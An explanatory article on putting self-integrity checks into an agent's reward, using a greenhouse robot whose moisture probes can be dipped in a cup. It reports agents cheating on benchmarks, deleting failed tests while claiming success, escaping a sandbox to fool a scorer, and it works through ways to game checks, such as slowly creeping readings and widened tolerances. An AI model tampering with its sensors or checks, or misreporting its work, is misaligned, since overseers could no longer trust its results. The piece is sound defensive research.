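# Making an Agent's Objective Depend on Checks of Its Own Sensors and Predictors

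## Agents, sensors and the case for checking them

An artificial agent is a program, sometimes with a body, that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents by trial and error, gives the agent a numerical reward after it acts and adjusts the agent to increase that reward. The reward usually depends on a sensor or automatic test, so an agent can raise it either by doing the job or by corrupting the measurement. One proposed remedy is to include a *self-integrity check* in what the agent maximises. The check tests whether the agent's own sensors, predictors or code still work as intended, usually by comparing them with one another, and the agent receives less reward when the check fails.

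An agent's *objective* is what it maximises, either a reward signal it receives or a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. A *sensor* turns some part of the world into a reading. A robot's sensor may be a camera or a thermometer, and for a program that writes software, the test suite serves as a sensor. The *predictor* is the part of the agent that forecasts observations, outcomes or rewards.

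In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put these parts together in a general form. At each step the agent outputs an action a and receives an observation o. The record of everything so far is the history h, and the utility function u gives every history a number between 0 and 1. The predictor ρ supplies the probability of each possible next observation. The agent takes the action with the highest value v, where

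v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | h, a) · [ w · u(hao) + max v(hao, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next observations, hao is the history with the new action and observation added, w is the weight of that moment, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. For a reinforcement-learning agent, each observation includes a reward, and the utility of a history is its latest reward. The formula has no term for the state of the world, which matters to the agent only through its effect on the next observation.

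### A reading and the thing it measures

Suppose a robot tends one bed in a greenhouse. Two probes in the soil measure moisture on a scale from 0 (dry) to 1 (standing water), and every hour the robot earns the average of the two readings. The owner wants moist soil. The robot can hold the bed at about 0.7 by watering steadily. It can also pull out the probes and stand them in a cup of water, where both read 1. Over 24 hours, it earns about 16.8 if it waters the bed, or 24 if it leaves the probes in the cup and lets the bed dry out.

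Both probes in the cup correctly report how wet their surroundings are, and the robot correctly maximises its reward. The robot would have no reason to use the cup if its objective were defined on the soil itself, but the owner cannot observe the soil's moisture directly and so defined the objective in terms of the probes' readings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes this as a general problem. An agent can confirm the state of the world only through imperfect perception, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes instead of cleaning.

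In principle, some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true goal. For the greenhouse, that function would have to take account of the whole record, including the moment when the robot pulled up the probes. Amodei and colleagues note that such functions are often too hard to use because they involve long and complicated dependencies. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead, provided that the model is accurate.

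Putting the probes in a cup is an example of *tampering*, which means changing a sensor, predictor or reward channel so that it reports something better than the truth. Tampering is possible because a physical sensor or circuit has to compute even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, and an agent with enough reach can interfere with that hardware. Amodei and colleagues thought tampering was an especially difficult failure to avoid. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and cites a theoretical argument that tampering together with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward wherever it is feasible. Self-preservation is part of the strategy because the agent has to keep receiving the reward. A greenhouse robot with its probes in a cup would also have to stop the owner from putting them back.

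Ring and Orseau described an extreme version of the cup, the *delusion box*, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. An inner environment produces an observation, the box applies a function to it, and the agent sees only the result. At every step, the agent sends an instruction to the inner environment and a program to the box that specifies the function. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The cup, by comparison, can produce only one reading, and the robot has to carry the probes to it.

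A reward-maximising agent will program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever, and it does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward from honest work. Using the box is worth more than P, because the trick pays 1 whenever it works. Ring and Orseau value honest work as generously as they can, at r̄ if there is a box and a perfect 1 if there is none, which puts it below P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore turns to the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). With r̄ = 0.7, as in the greenhouse, that is about 0.77. If the soil drained so fast that honest watering earned only 0.3, the limit would drop to 0.59, so a harder job gives the agent a reason to cheat on weaker evidence. (Not every design behaves this way: an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward has no lasting use for the box.)

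### How often current agents cheat

Delusion boxes are a thought experiment, but many software agents can edit the files that decide whether their work passes. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, lists SpaceX's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, at the bottom of the table.

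The ranking of the leading agents is uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) ran each variant of a scenario five times and reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for such noise to explain.

These are rates of cheating, a much broader category than sensor tampering. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent whose task was to free space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Every measurement in that case was accurate, so a test of the agent's sensors would have found nothing wrong. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, offers agents a similar mixture of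 shortcuts. They can skip verification steps, infer answers from stray metadata, or tamper with functions that the evaluation relies on. Only the last is tampering in the sense used here. In the greenhouse, a robot that floods the bed until the roots rot has accurate probes but a bad objective.

User reports suggest that tampering is a small share of the problems people have with AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into categories that can overlap. Metric spoofing accounts for 2.4% and test tampering for 1.2%, compared with 17.2% for destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users are more likely to notice a missing folder than a well-forged result, so the true share of tampering may well be higher.

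Recordings of actual work avoid part of that bias. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the set, which is close to removing a sensor.

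Tampering also happens on a larger scale. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their offline sandbox and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

The experiment closest to the greenhouse is small. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a 2017 set of grid-shaped test worlds into text and let language models act in them. In one, Tomato Watering, an agent can water plants or step onto a tile that makes every plant look watered. The observed reward counts plants that look watered, and a hidden score counts plants that actually are. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both,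 so there is no sign that it used the tile.

The first result is weak evidence of intent, because the models saw only the grid, their own position and the available actions, and were not told the goal. GPT-5-mini also collected only about a quarter of the roughly 55 points an agent could get by exploiting the tile fully. But when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the reward by reinforcement learning, using other worlds from the same set, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. These models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding habit early, and they settled into it before they found the safe alternative.

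### From a list of remedies to a check in the objective

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed ten approaches to such failures, which they described as preliminary. Several include some form of self-integrity check. They pointed out that an agent can search for flaws in its reward function while the reward function stays fixed. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations that the system rates highly and a human would rate low. More generally, a system might have several parts, trained on different objectives, that check one another. They said that the part that checks must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the part that seeks reward, and this condition still applies.

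They also proposed penalising the agent's plan rather than the act itself. Once an agent has replaced its reward function, later penalties have no effect, because the replacement now determines its reward. But an agent that plans with a model of the future considers the replacement before carrying it out, so designers can attach negative reward to that plan. The greenhouse robot would lose reward for deciding to carry the probes to the cup, while the probes were still in the soil and reporting properly.

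Two simpler items on the list show what a check has to add. Capping the reward at 0.7 removes the extra reward for using the cup, but the robot can still get 0.7 that way without doing any work. Combining several measures works better. If the reward is the lower of the robot's two readings instead of their average, the robot gains nothing by dipping one probe, but it can still get the full reward by dipping both. Amodei and colleagues warned that some bad behaviour will affect all the measures in a correlated way.

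So the greenhouse needs a third moisture estimate that doesn't come from a probe in the cup, and the robot's predictor could supply one. Each hour the predictor forecasts the bed's moisture from the water that has passed through the robot's valve, the temperature, and the bed's previous moisture. The robot gets its reward only if the forecast and the two probes agree within some tolerance. If the robot has not watered since morning, the forecast might be 0.4. Two probes in a cup would read 1, so the check would fail and the robot would get no reward for that hour, whereas watering the bed would still earn it 0.7.

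The best argument for putting the check in the objective is that the robot then uses its own planning to protect its sensors. A camera, an inspector or a separate alarm program has to recognise each trick the robot finds, and helps only while it is running and someone acts on it. If the check is in the objective, a corroded probe whose readings differ from its neighbour's lowers the robot's reward, so the robot has a reason to clean it. A plan that would leave the readings in doubt scores badly before the robot carries it out, whether or not the owner is present. A more capable robot also foresees more of the ways its sensors might fail.

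The robot also foresees more ways to pass the check, which is the main worry. It still chooses actions by maximising a number, which now also depends on the check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence of how agents respond when success depends on passing a test. It reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's submission. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The tests examined the agents' work rather than their sensors, and the experiments varied what agents saw rather than how they were trained. The results are therefore at best a hint about how a robot would behave after learning over thousands of hours what a passing check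 is worth.

The robot would be *gaming the check* if it passed without having the property that the check tests. It could run the usual amount of water down the drain and stand both probes in a pot of damp soil, so that the forecast and readings agree at 0.7 while the bed is dry. This earns no more reward than watering the bed, so the check has at least removed most of the gain from cheating. A predictor that keeps learning from the probes is a more serious weakness. If it learns to forecast the readings instead of the soil's moisture, then after the probes have spent enough hours in the cup, the forecast and both readings will agree at 1 and the robot will get full reward. If the robot can change the code that compares these signals, it can also widen the tolerance to 1 so that every reading passes.

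## What a self-integrity check can detect

The *detection rate* of a self-integrity check, p, is the probability that the check fails when there is tampering. Its *false-alarm rate*, q, is the probability that it fails when there is none. A check is useful only if p is well above q.

| Check | Input | It fails when | An error it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant sensors | Several readings of one quantity | The readings differ too much | All the probes are in the same cup |
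| Reading against forecast | A reading and the predictor's forecast of it | The gap is too large | The predictor has learned from false readings |
| Several predictors | Separate forecasts of the same thing | The forecasts spread too widely | The predictors' training data had a common flaw |
| Coherent probabilities | Probabilities of related statements | They break a law of probability | Every answer is 50% |
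| Unchanged code | A program and a fingerprint of the approved version | The fingerprints differ | The approved version was already wrong |

Engineers have long used self-integrity checks to find faults in aircraft and other machines. But faults such as a stuck sensor are accidental, so a check that finds them reliably may do much worse against an agent that gains by passing it.

### Two probes and a threshold

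Suppose the greenhouse robot's two moisture probes use a finer scale, from 0 to 100, and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1 point. Every second, the robot subtracts one reading from the other. Because the noise in the two probes is independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points. An alarm sounds if the readings differ by more than three times that, or 4.24 points. Normally distributed noise exceeds three standard deviations about 0.27% of the time, so 86,400 tests a day produce about 233 false alarms.

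Suppose one probe reads 6 points too high. The difference between the readings then varies around 6 instead of 0, and it stays under the threshold only when noise lowers it by more than 1.76, so the test catches the bias about 89% of the time. If both probes read 6 points too high, the errors cancel in the subtraction, and the alarm sounds 0.27% of the time, as often as when nothing is wrong. The rate would be the same if both read 30 points too high.

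A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more biases. At 5.66, or four standard deviations, there are only five or six false alarms a day, but the test catches a bias of 6 on one probe only about 60% of the time. It works better to average each probe over four seconds and keep the threshold at 4.24. The robot then catches that bias more than 99% of the time and has a false alarm about once in 60 years. This assumes that the noise is independent from one second to the next. A wet patch around one probe can last for hours, and averaging over seconds won't remove its effect.

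Airliners carry a check of this form. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX after it crashed twice within five months, and lists reliance on a single sensor among the problems Boeing had to fix. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a high reading made the software push the nose down. The revised software compares two sensors and ignores their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It does not need to work out which sensor is wrong, because the aircraft can do without the nose-down function for the rest of the flight.

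### Finding the faulty sensor

If one probe reads 70 and the other 76, either could be wrong, and the difference doesn't show which. A third probe usually makes it possible to tell. A fault in probe B changes the differences A − B and B − C but not A − C, and no single fault in A or C produces that pattern. Even so, *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls locating a fault significantly more difficult than detecting one. The greenhouse robot must locate the fault to keep working with the good probes instead of stopping.

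A GPS receiver needs four satellites to fix its position in three dimensions. The FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of a manual for pilots, describes how a receiver can perform "integrity monitoring on itself" by testing whether the signals are consistent. It needs a fifth satellite to detect a bad signal and a sixth to identify and exclude it.

The two probes could not come close to meeting the FAA's requirements for GPS receivers. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) reports that the FAA then required a receiver to detect a dangerous position error with a probability of at least 0.999 and to raise no more than 0.002 alarms an hour. The probes, tested every second, raise nearly ten an hour.

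The same report calculated how often a receiver would have enough well-placed satellites to run these tests during certain landing approaches. With 21 working satellites and the deliberately degraded signals of the 1990s, it could test for a fault about 71% of the time but identify the faulty satellite only 38% of the time. Adding readings from an altimeter, which measures air pressure, raised these figures to 91% and 81%. But the FAA warns pilots not to enter the altitude computed by GPS, because errors in that altitude would invalidate the monitoring. The receiver would have as many inputs as it does with an altimeter, but one would be derived from the others.

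A GPS receiver also has separate warnings for a failed test and for a test it cannot run. The second case matters for an agent's objective because, if the greenhouse robot gets full reward whenever the check cannot run, it can get the same reward by unplugging a probe as by passing the check.

### Shared error

A *shared error*, such as both probes reading 6 points too high, affects all the compared parts alike, so they still agree. Adding sensors and taking a majority vote does not help if the error affects most of them. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes a flight on which two of three angle-of-attack sensors stuck at the same wrong value. They read 4.5 degrees when the limit for that speed was 4.2, so the software lowered the nose to prevent a stall. The flight computer rejected the reading from the third sensor, which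 was working properly, because it was programmed to treat two similar values as correct. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a safety order from the European regulator, records that the crew regained control.

Flight Safety Foundation summarises the French investigation of an earlier accident, in which an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in 2008, killing all seven people aboard. Ice had blocked two of its three angle-of-attack sensors at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, both ordinary values for cruising. The crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to test its automatic stall protection, which never engaged. Investigators also faulted the crew's preparation and the low altitude of the test. The frozen readings were half a degree apart, so a check like the 737's, with its threshold of 5.5 degrees, would have passed them.

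The ice all came from water used three days earlier, when workers rinsed the aircraft at high pressure, probably without masking the sensors properly. If each of two sensors froze independently on one flight in 10,000, both would freeze together on one flight in 100 million. That calculation doesn't apply when the same rinse wets both sensors, because their failures are no longer independent.

An agent that gains by tampering has a reason to produce shared errors deliberately, and moving the probes into a cup of water is an easy way to do it. Designers can make this harder by choosing sensors that work on different principles. A scale under the greenhouse bed would measure water by weight, so moving the probes would not affect it, but the agent could still fool it by putting bricks on the bed. Forged radio signals pose the same problem for GPS. According to the FAA, a receiver's self-monitoring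 is only partially effective against false signals.

### Forecasts, and predictors that keep learning

The spare probes and satellites are examples of *hardware redundancy*. *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis* (2017), a paper on drones, gives *analytical redundancy* as the alternative, in which a model of the machine supplies the value for comparison. The *residual* is the reading minus the forecast, r = y − ŷ. Ideally it is zero when nothing is wrong, but *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) notes that sensor noise and model errors make statistical tests necessary. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) applies the idea to an X-ray laser in Germany. A model of the machine's cavities gives equations that the measured signals should satisfy when there is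 no fault, and a likelihood test checks whether they deviate by more than noise would explain.

In the greenhouse, the robot can compare each probe with a forecast based on the water it has supplied. Suppose the forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1 for the probes. The residual then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, and a threshold of three standard deviations is 9.5. If both probes read 6 points too high, each probe's residual crosses the threshold about 13.5% of the time. This detection rate is poor, but it is 50 times the rate from comparing the probes with each other. If the forecast is 70 and both probes are in the cup, the residual is about 30 and an alarm is practically certain.

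This advantage disappears if the predictor keeps learning from the probes, because training reduces the residual, which is the gap between the predictor's forecasts and the readings.

Suppose that each hour the predictor shifts its forecasts by a tenth of its latest error. When the probes go into the cup, the residual jumps to 30. After t hours it is 30 × 0.9ᵗ, which falls below the threshold after eleven hours and reaches 2.4 after a day. By then the alarm hardly ever sounds. The robot could avoid even the first day's alarms by raising the readings gradually, by 0.2 points an hour. The forecast would stay about 2 points behind, and the alarm would sound only about 1% of the time. After 150 hours, the readings would be 30 points too high. Training only on readings that pass the check would stop the sudden jump from corrupting the predictor, but would do little to stop the gradual rise from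 doing so.

Designers could instead stop training the predictor once they have tested it. But as the soil compacts and the plants grow, its forecasts will become less accurate and false alarms will increase.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a physical tamper sensor for computers. Two antennas inside a metal case measure how radio waves travel between them. Opening the case or inserting an object changes the pattern. If the pattern departs too far from a reference recorded at the start, an alarm goes off and the computer erases its secret data. Setting the alarm threshold too low causes needless shutdowns or even a permanently unusable device, but with a threshold that is too high, the sensor may miss an attack.

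To measure this trade-off, they ran a server for ten days while its processor alternated between idle and full load. A robot repeatedly lowered a 1 mm thick needle 40 mm into the case through holes in the lid. They had already recorded 300 normal patterns and discarded the 30% of radio frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold set so that no normal measurement caused an alarm, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the time. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

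These results probably overstate how well the sensor would detect a real attacker. The lid had 170 holes that a needle would fit through, and the 117 tested were in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. Staat and colleagues suggest a needle made mostly of plastic as a possible attack, but they did not test one. They also chose the threshold using the same ten days of measurements in which they counted no false alarms, so new measurements might produce some.

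For slow ageing, they propose renewing the reference gradually, but they warn that someone would first have to study the attacks this makes possible. The creeping probe readings are one such attack. If a check cannot run because the monitor has lost power, they count this as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off.

### Agreement among predictors and within one

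A robot can also compare several forecasts before any reading arrives. Its designers train a few predictors from different random starting points, or on different samples of data, and measure how much their forecasts differ for the same history and action. If the data contain no frosts, the predictors can't learn from them what frost does to the bed, and their forecasts for a freezing night will probably disagree. The check is therefore good at flagging unfamiliar situations but much worse at finding errors in the data that all the predictors learned from. Five predictors trained on a month of readings from the cup will all forecast a wet bed. Ensembles of reward models, which score an agent's work, can share errors in the same way.

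An agent can check a single predictor for coherence without using any sensor. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that the bed is moist and 0.3 that it is not. These add up to 1.2, so at least one is wrong. But a coherent predictor can still be uninformative or inaccurate. If it answers 50% to every question, it always satisfies P(A) + P(not A) = 1. It also passes if it gives a 99% chance that the bed is moist and a 1% chance that it is not, while the plants are wilting in dry soil.

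One might hope that confidence and coherence together would pick out the truth. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed a method on this basis, contrast-consistent search, for finding what a language model knows. They present the model with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A small classifier takes the model's internal activity in each case and outputs a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Nobody gives the classifier the right answers during training. It learns by minimising this loss, summed over all the questions:

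[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The part in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other part penalises hedging, so it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and zero when one is 1 and the other is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss does not single out knowledge. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for instance according to whether it has an even number of letters. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the square bracket becomes h − h = 0, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also 0, so the loss is zero. With ten questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the answers, all with zero loss, and only one is entirely correct. A second theorem, for a symmetrical version of the loss, covers classifiers that are less than certain. Replacing each probability with 1 minus itself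 on any chosen set of questions changes the answers but not the loss.

These proofs show that a wrong classifier can score perfectly, but not that training will find one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level (50%), and in many training runs the classifier learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

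In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the classifiers tended to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer that followed. The coherence requirement seems to have contributed little, since a standard statistical method without it made similar predictions.

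They expect better methods to avoid distractions as crude as "Banana" but remain vulnerable to Alice. A capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be roughly coherent. This conjecture is plausible, and it applies to the greenhouse. A predictor of what the owner would conclude from the probes can be as coherent as a predictor of the soil's moisture, but only the moisture predictor helps when the probes are in the cup.

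### Unchanged code

Checking that code is unchanged avoids the problem of noise. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the fingerprint. The designers store the fingerprint of the approved program. Before each run, a separate device computes the fingerprint of the current program, and the check fails if the two differ. False alarms and missed changes are both extremely rare, so this check could stop the greenhouse robot from widening the tolerance in its own comparison of the probes.

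The device that makes the comparison has to be out of the robot's reach. If the program reports its own fingerprint, an altered version can output the old one. A predictor that trains every hour also changes its stored numbers every hour, so the designers must either freeze those numbers or leave them out of the fingerprint. If they leave them out, false readings can corrupt the predictor without changing any of the code the device checks. The device also can't detect that the probes have been moved to a cup, because moving them doesn't change the code.

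## Putting the check into the reward

A check that detects tampering changes what the greenhouse robot does only if the result enters the robot's objective. Designers can do this in three ways. A *penalty* subtracts reward when the check fails, a *gate* gives reward only when the check passes, and a *constraint* forbids actions that the robot expects will make the check fail. Penalties and gates change only the reward for tampering and still allow the robot to do it, so whether they work depends on how much the robot could gain by tampering and how often the check is right.

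### The greenhouse as a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows what an agent's decision affects and how those effects change what the agent maximises. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is a *decision* node, and the person's fitness, which the program tries to maximise, is a *utility* node. Everything else, such as the person's physical activity, is a *chance* node. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and arrows into the decision show what the program knows when it decides. The program cannot measure physical activity, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker.

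In the greenhouse, the decision is the robot's next action and the utility is its reward. The arrows are:

- action → soil moisture → probe readings → reward
- action → probe readings, because the robot can move the probes
- action → forecast, because the predictor uses the amount of water that has passed through the valve
- probe readings → check, and forecast → check
- check → reward

No arrow goes straight from soil moisture to reward, because the owner cannot observe the moisture directly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the general rule that a training objective cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not observe. Their example is a program that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but nobody measures sunshine, so nobody can directly reward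 the program for being right about it. The greenhouse check adds another measured quantity between the soil and the reward, but there is still no direct arrow from one to the other.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to gain by controlling something in such a diagram. Take any node X. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent chose action d, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if X alone took that value while everything else stayed as it was. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is some action d for which

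E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent knows when it decides. Suppose the robot waters the bed as usual, but the check alone comes out as it would if one probe were in a cup. The check fails and the reward drops, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the check.

They also prove a criterion that uses only the diagram's arrows. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The path action → probe readings → check → reward meets this condition. The readings, the forecast and the soil moisture also lie on such paths. The owner wants the robot to control the moisture, so the criterion does not separate wanted control from unwanted control.

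An agent has a control incentive on something only if its actions can affect that thing and that thing affects its reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, criticise an earlier concept that counted anything an agent would benefit from setting. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no means of doing so. In the greenhouse, sunshine dries the soil and so affects the reward, but the robot cannot affect the sunshine and so has no control incentive on it. Designers cannot usefully put the check out of the robot's reach in the same way, because a check that no action could affect would fail just as often with tampering as without it. Any useful check that feeds the reward therefore creates a path from the robot's actions through the check to the reward.

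Under the criterion, the absence of a path rules out an incentive, whatever the numbers. A path shows only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, and the numbers in a particular greenhouse may not. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure the relative strength of incentives and that the designer has to know the causal relationships. Diagrams are also harder to use when those relationships change, as they do when a predictor keeps learning from the probes. An incentive is also not the same as an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the reasons for which an agent chose its policy from whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling something, although the same graphical criteria apply to both.

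Some designs remove paths from an agent's actions to its reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, which it can increase by making users' opinions more extreme. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, changing anyone's opinions no longer earns it anything. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes designs of this kind against tampering with the reward function and with its inputs. *MONA* (2025) limits how far ahead the paths run. A MONA agent optimises only the immediate result and an overseer's approval, so it has a control incentive over only the immediate state and rewards, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way has one over every later state and reward. A check in the reward leaves the old paths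 in place and adds another, so it has to make tampering earn the agent less than it would get without tampering.

Describing the bargain in words is probably not enough. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) argues that an incentive has to enter the agent's decision problem, and tests this in 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks. Incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while changing the models' computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. Su measured task success rather than honesty, but telling a model in a prompt that it will lose points is clearly different from penalizing it in training.

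### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the robot can work honestly, tamper or do nothing in each period. Honest work earns H, and tampering earns a larger amount, G. Each time the robot fails the check, it loses L but keeps whatever else it earned. The detection rate is p, the false-alarm rate during honest work is q, and an idle robot never fails the check. The expected rewards are H − qL for honest work, G − pL for tampering and 0 for idling.

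Honest work beats tampering if H − qL > G − pL. Provided that p is greater than q, this rearranges to

L > (G − H) / (p − q)

Honest work beats idling if H − qL > 0, which gives

L < H / q

Some penalty satisfies both conditions only if (G − H)/(p − q) is less than H/q. Multiplying out, the term qH cancels, and what remains is

p / q > G / H

The check must fail many times more often when the agent tampers than when it works honestly, and the more reward the agent gains by tampering, the larger that ratio must be.

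If H = 10, G = 100, p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the penalty must be more than 90/0.85 (about 106) and less than 10/0.05 (200).

| Penalty L | Honest work | Tampering | Idling | The robot's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | Tamper |
| 50 | 7.5 | 55 | 0 | Tamper |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Tamper |
| 150 | 2.5 | −35 | 0 | Work |
| 250 | −2.5 | −125 | 0 | Do nothing |

If the detection rate p falls to 0.5, the lower limit on the penalty rises to 90/0.45 = 200, which equals the upper limit. At that penalty, all three choices earn exactly zero, and no other penalty makes honest work the best choice. If p stays at 0.5 but the false alarm rate q is halved to 0.025, any penalty between about 189 and 400 works.

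Shared errors are the worst case. If both probes are in the same cup, comparing them gives p = q, so no penalty deters the robot. Designers also have to work out p for each trick, because a robot that plans ahead will choose the one with the highest G − pL. Suppose the penalty is 150 and a second trick earns 50 but sets off the check 20% of the time. It yields 50 − 30 = 20, compared with 2.5 from honest work, so the robot would prefer it to honest work even though the penalty deters the trick worth 100.

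Both rates must also cover the period for which the robot is rewarded. In the earlier example, the probes are compared every second and raise nearly ten false alarms an hour. If the robot loses L whenever any test in the hour fails, q is practically 1. The designers would have to average the readings first, or base the penalty on something less sensitive than a single alarm.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive a condition of the same form for trained language models. A *solver* answers a question, and an *auditor* decides whether to send the answer to a judge, which may make mistakes. Training discourages misbehaviour when

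a · (1 − 2ε) · (p − q) · (r_A − r_M) > Ω

Here a is the probability of an audit, and p and q are the judge's rates of correct and false accusations. The solver receives r_A after a good verdict and r_M after a bad one, and Ω is its extra gain from misbehaving. The term ε allows for accidents, such as a solver giving a false answer when it meant to give a true one. If there are no accidents and the auditor checks every answer, this is the lower limit on L. If the auditor checks only one answer in five, the penalty has to be five times as large. But honest work then triggers a fifth as many false alarms, so the upper limit also rises fivefold and the condition on p/q stays the same.

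The formula treats a as fixed, but an auditor in training also responds to rewards. It is rewarded for each catch and penalized for each audit and each false accusation, so it has less reason to audit when the solver is usually honest. At the equilibrium that Agarwal and colleagues calculate, the audit rate is Ω/(r_A − r_M), while the solver's honesty depends only on the auditor's rewards. Doubling the solver's penalty gap, r_A − r_M, therefore halves the audit rate but doesn't change the solver's honesty. They warn that training may never settle at this equilibrium, and they cite laboratory experiments in which people respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

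They therefore tried changing the rewards during training. One copy of a small coding model served as solver and another as auditor, while a controller switched among eight sets of rewards. The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29% with switching, but stayed at about 60% under two fixed sets of rewards. Each method had one training run. On a separate benchmark, the solver trained with switching again submitted less wrong code than one trained with a fixed pass-or-fail reward, but it declined more problems and solved fewer.

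### The upper limit

The same trade-off arises when institutions check people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies applicants who can either improve their position or fake it. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, with a penalty of 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant misreports. If the lender detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

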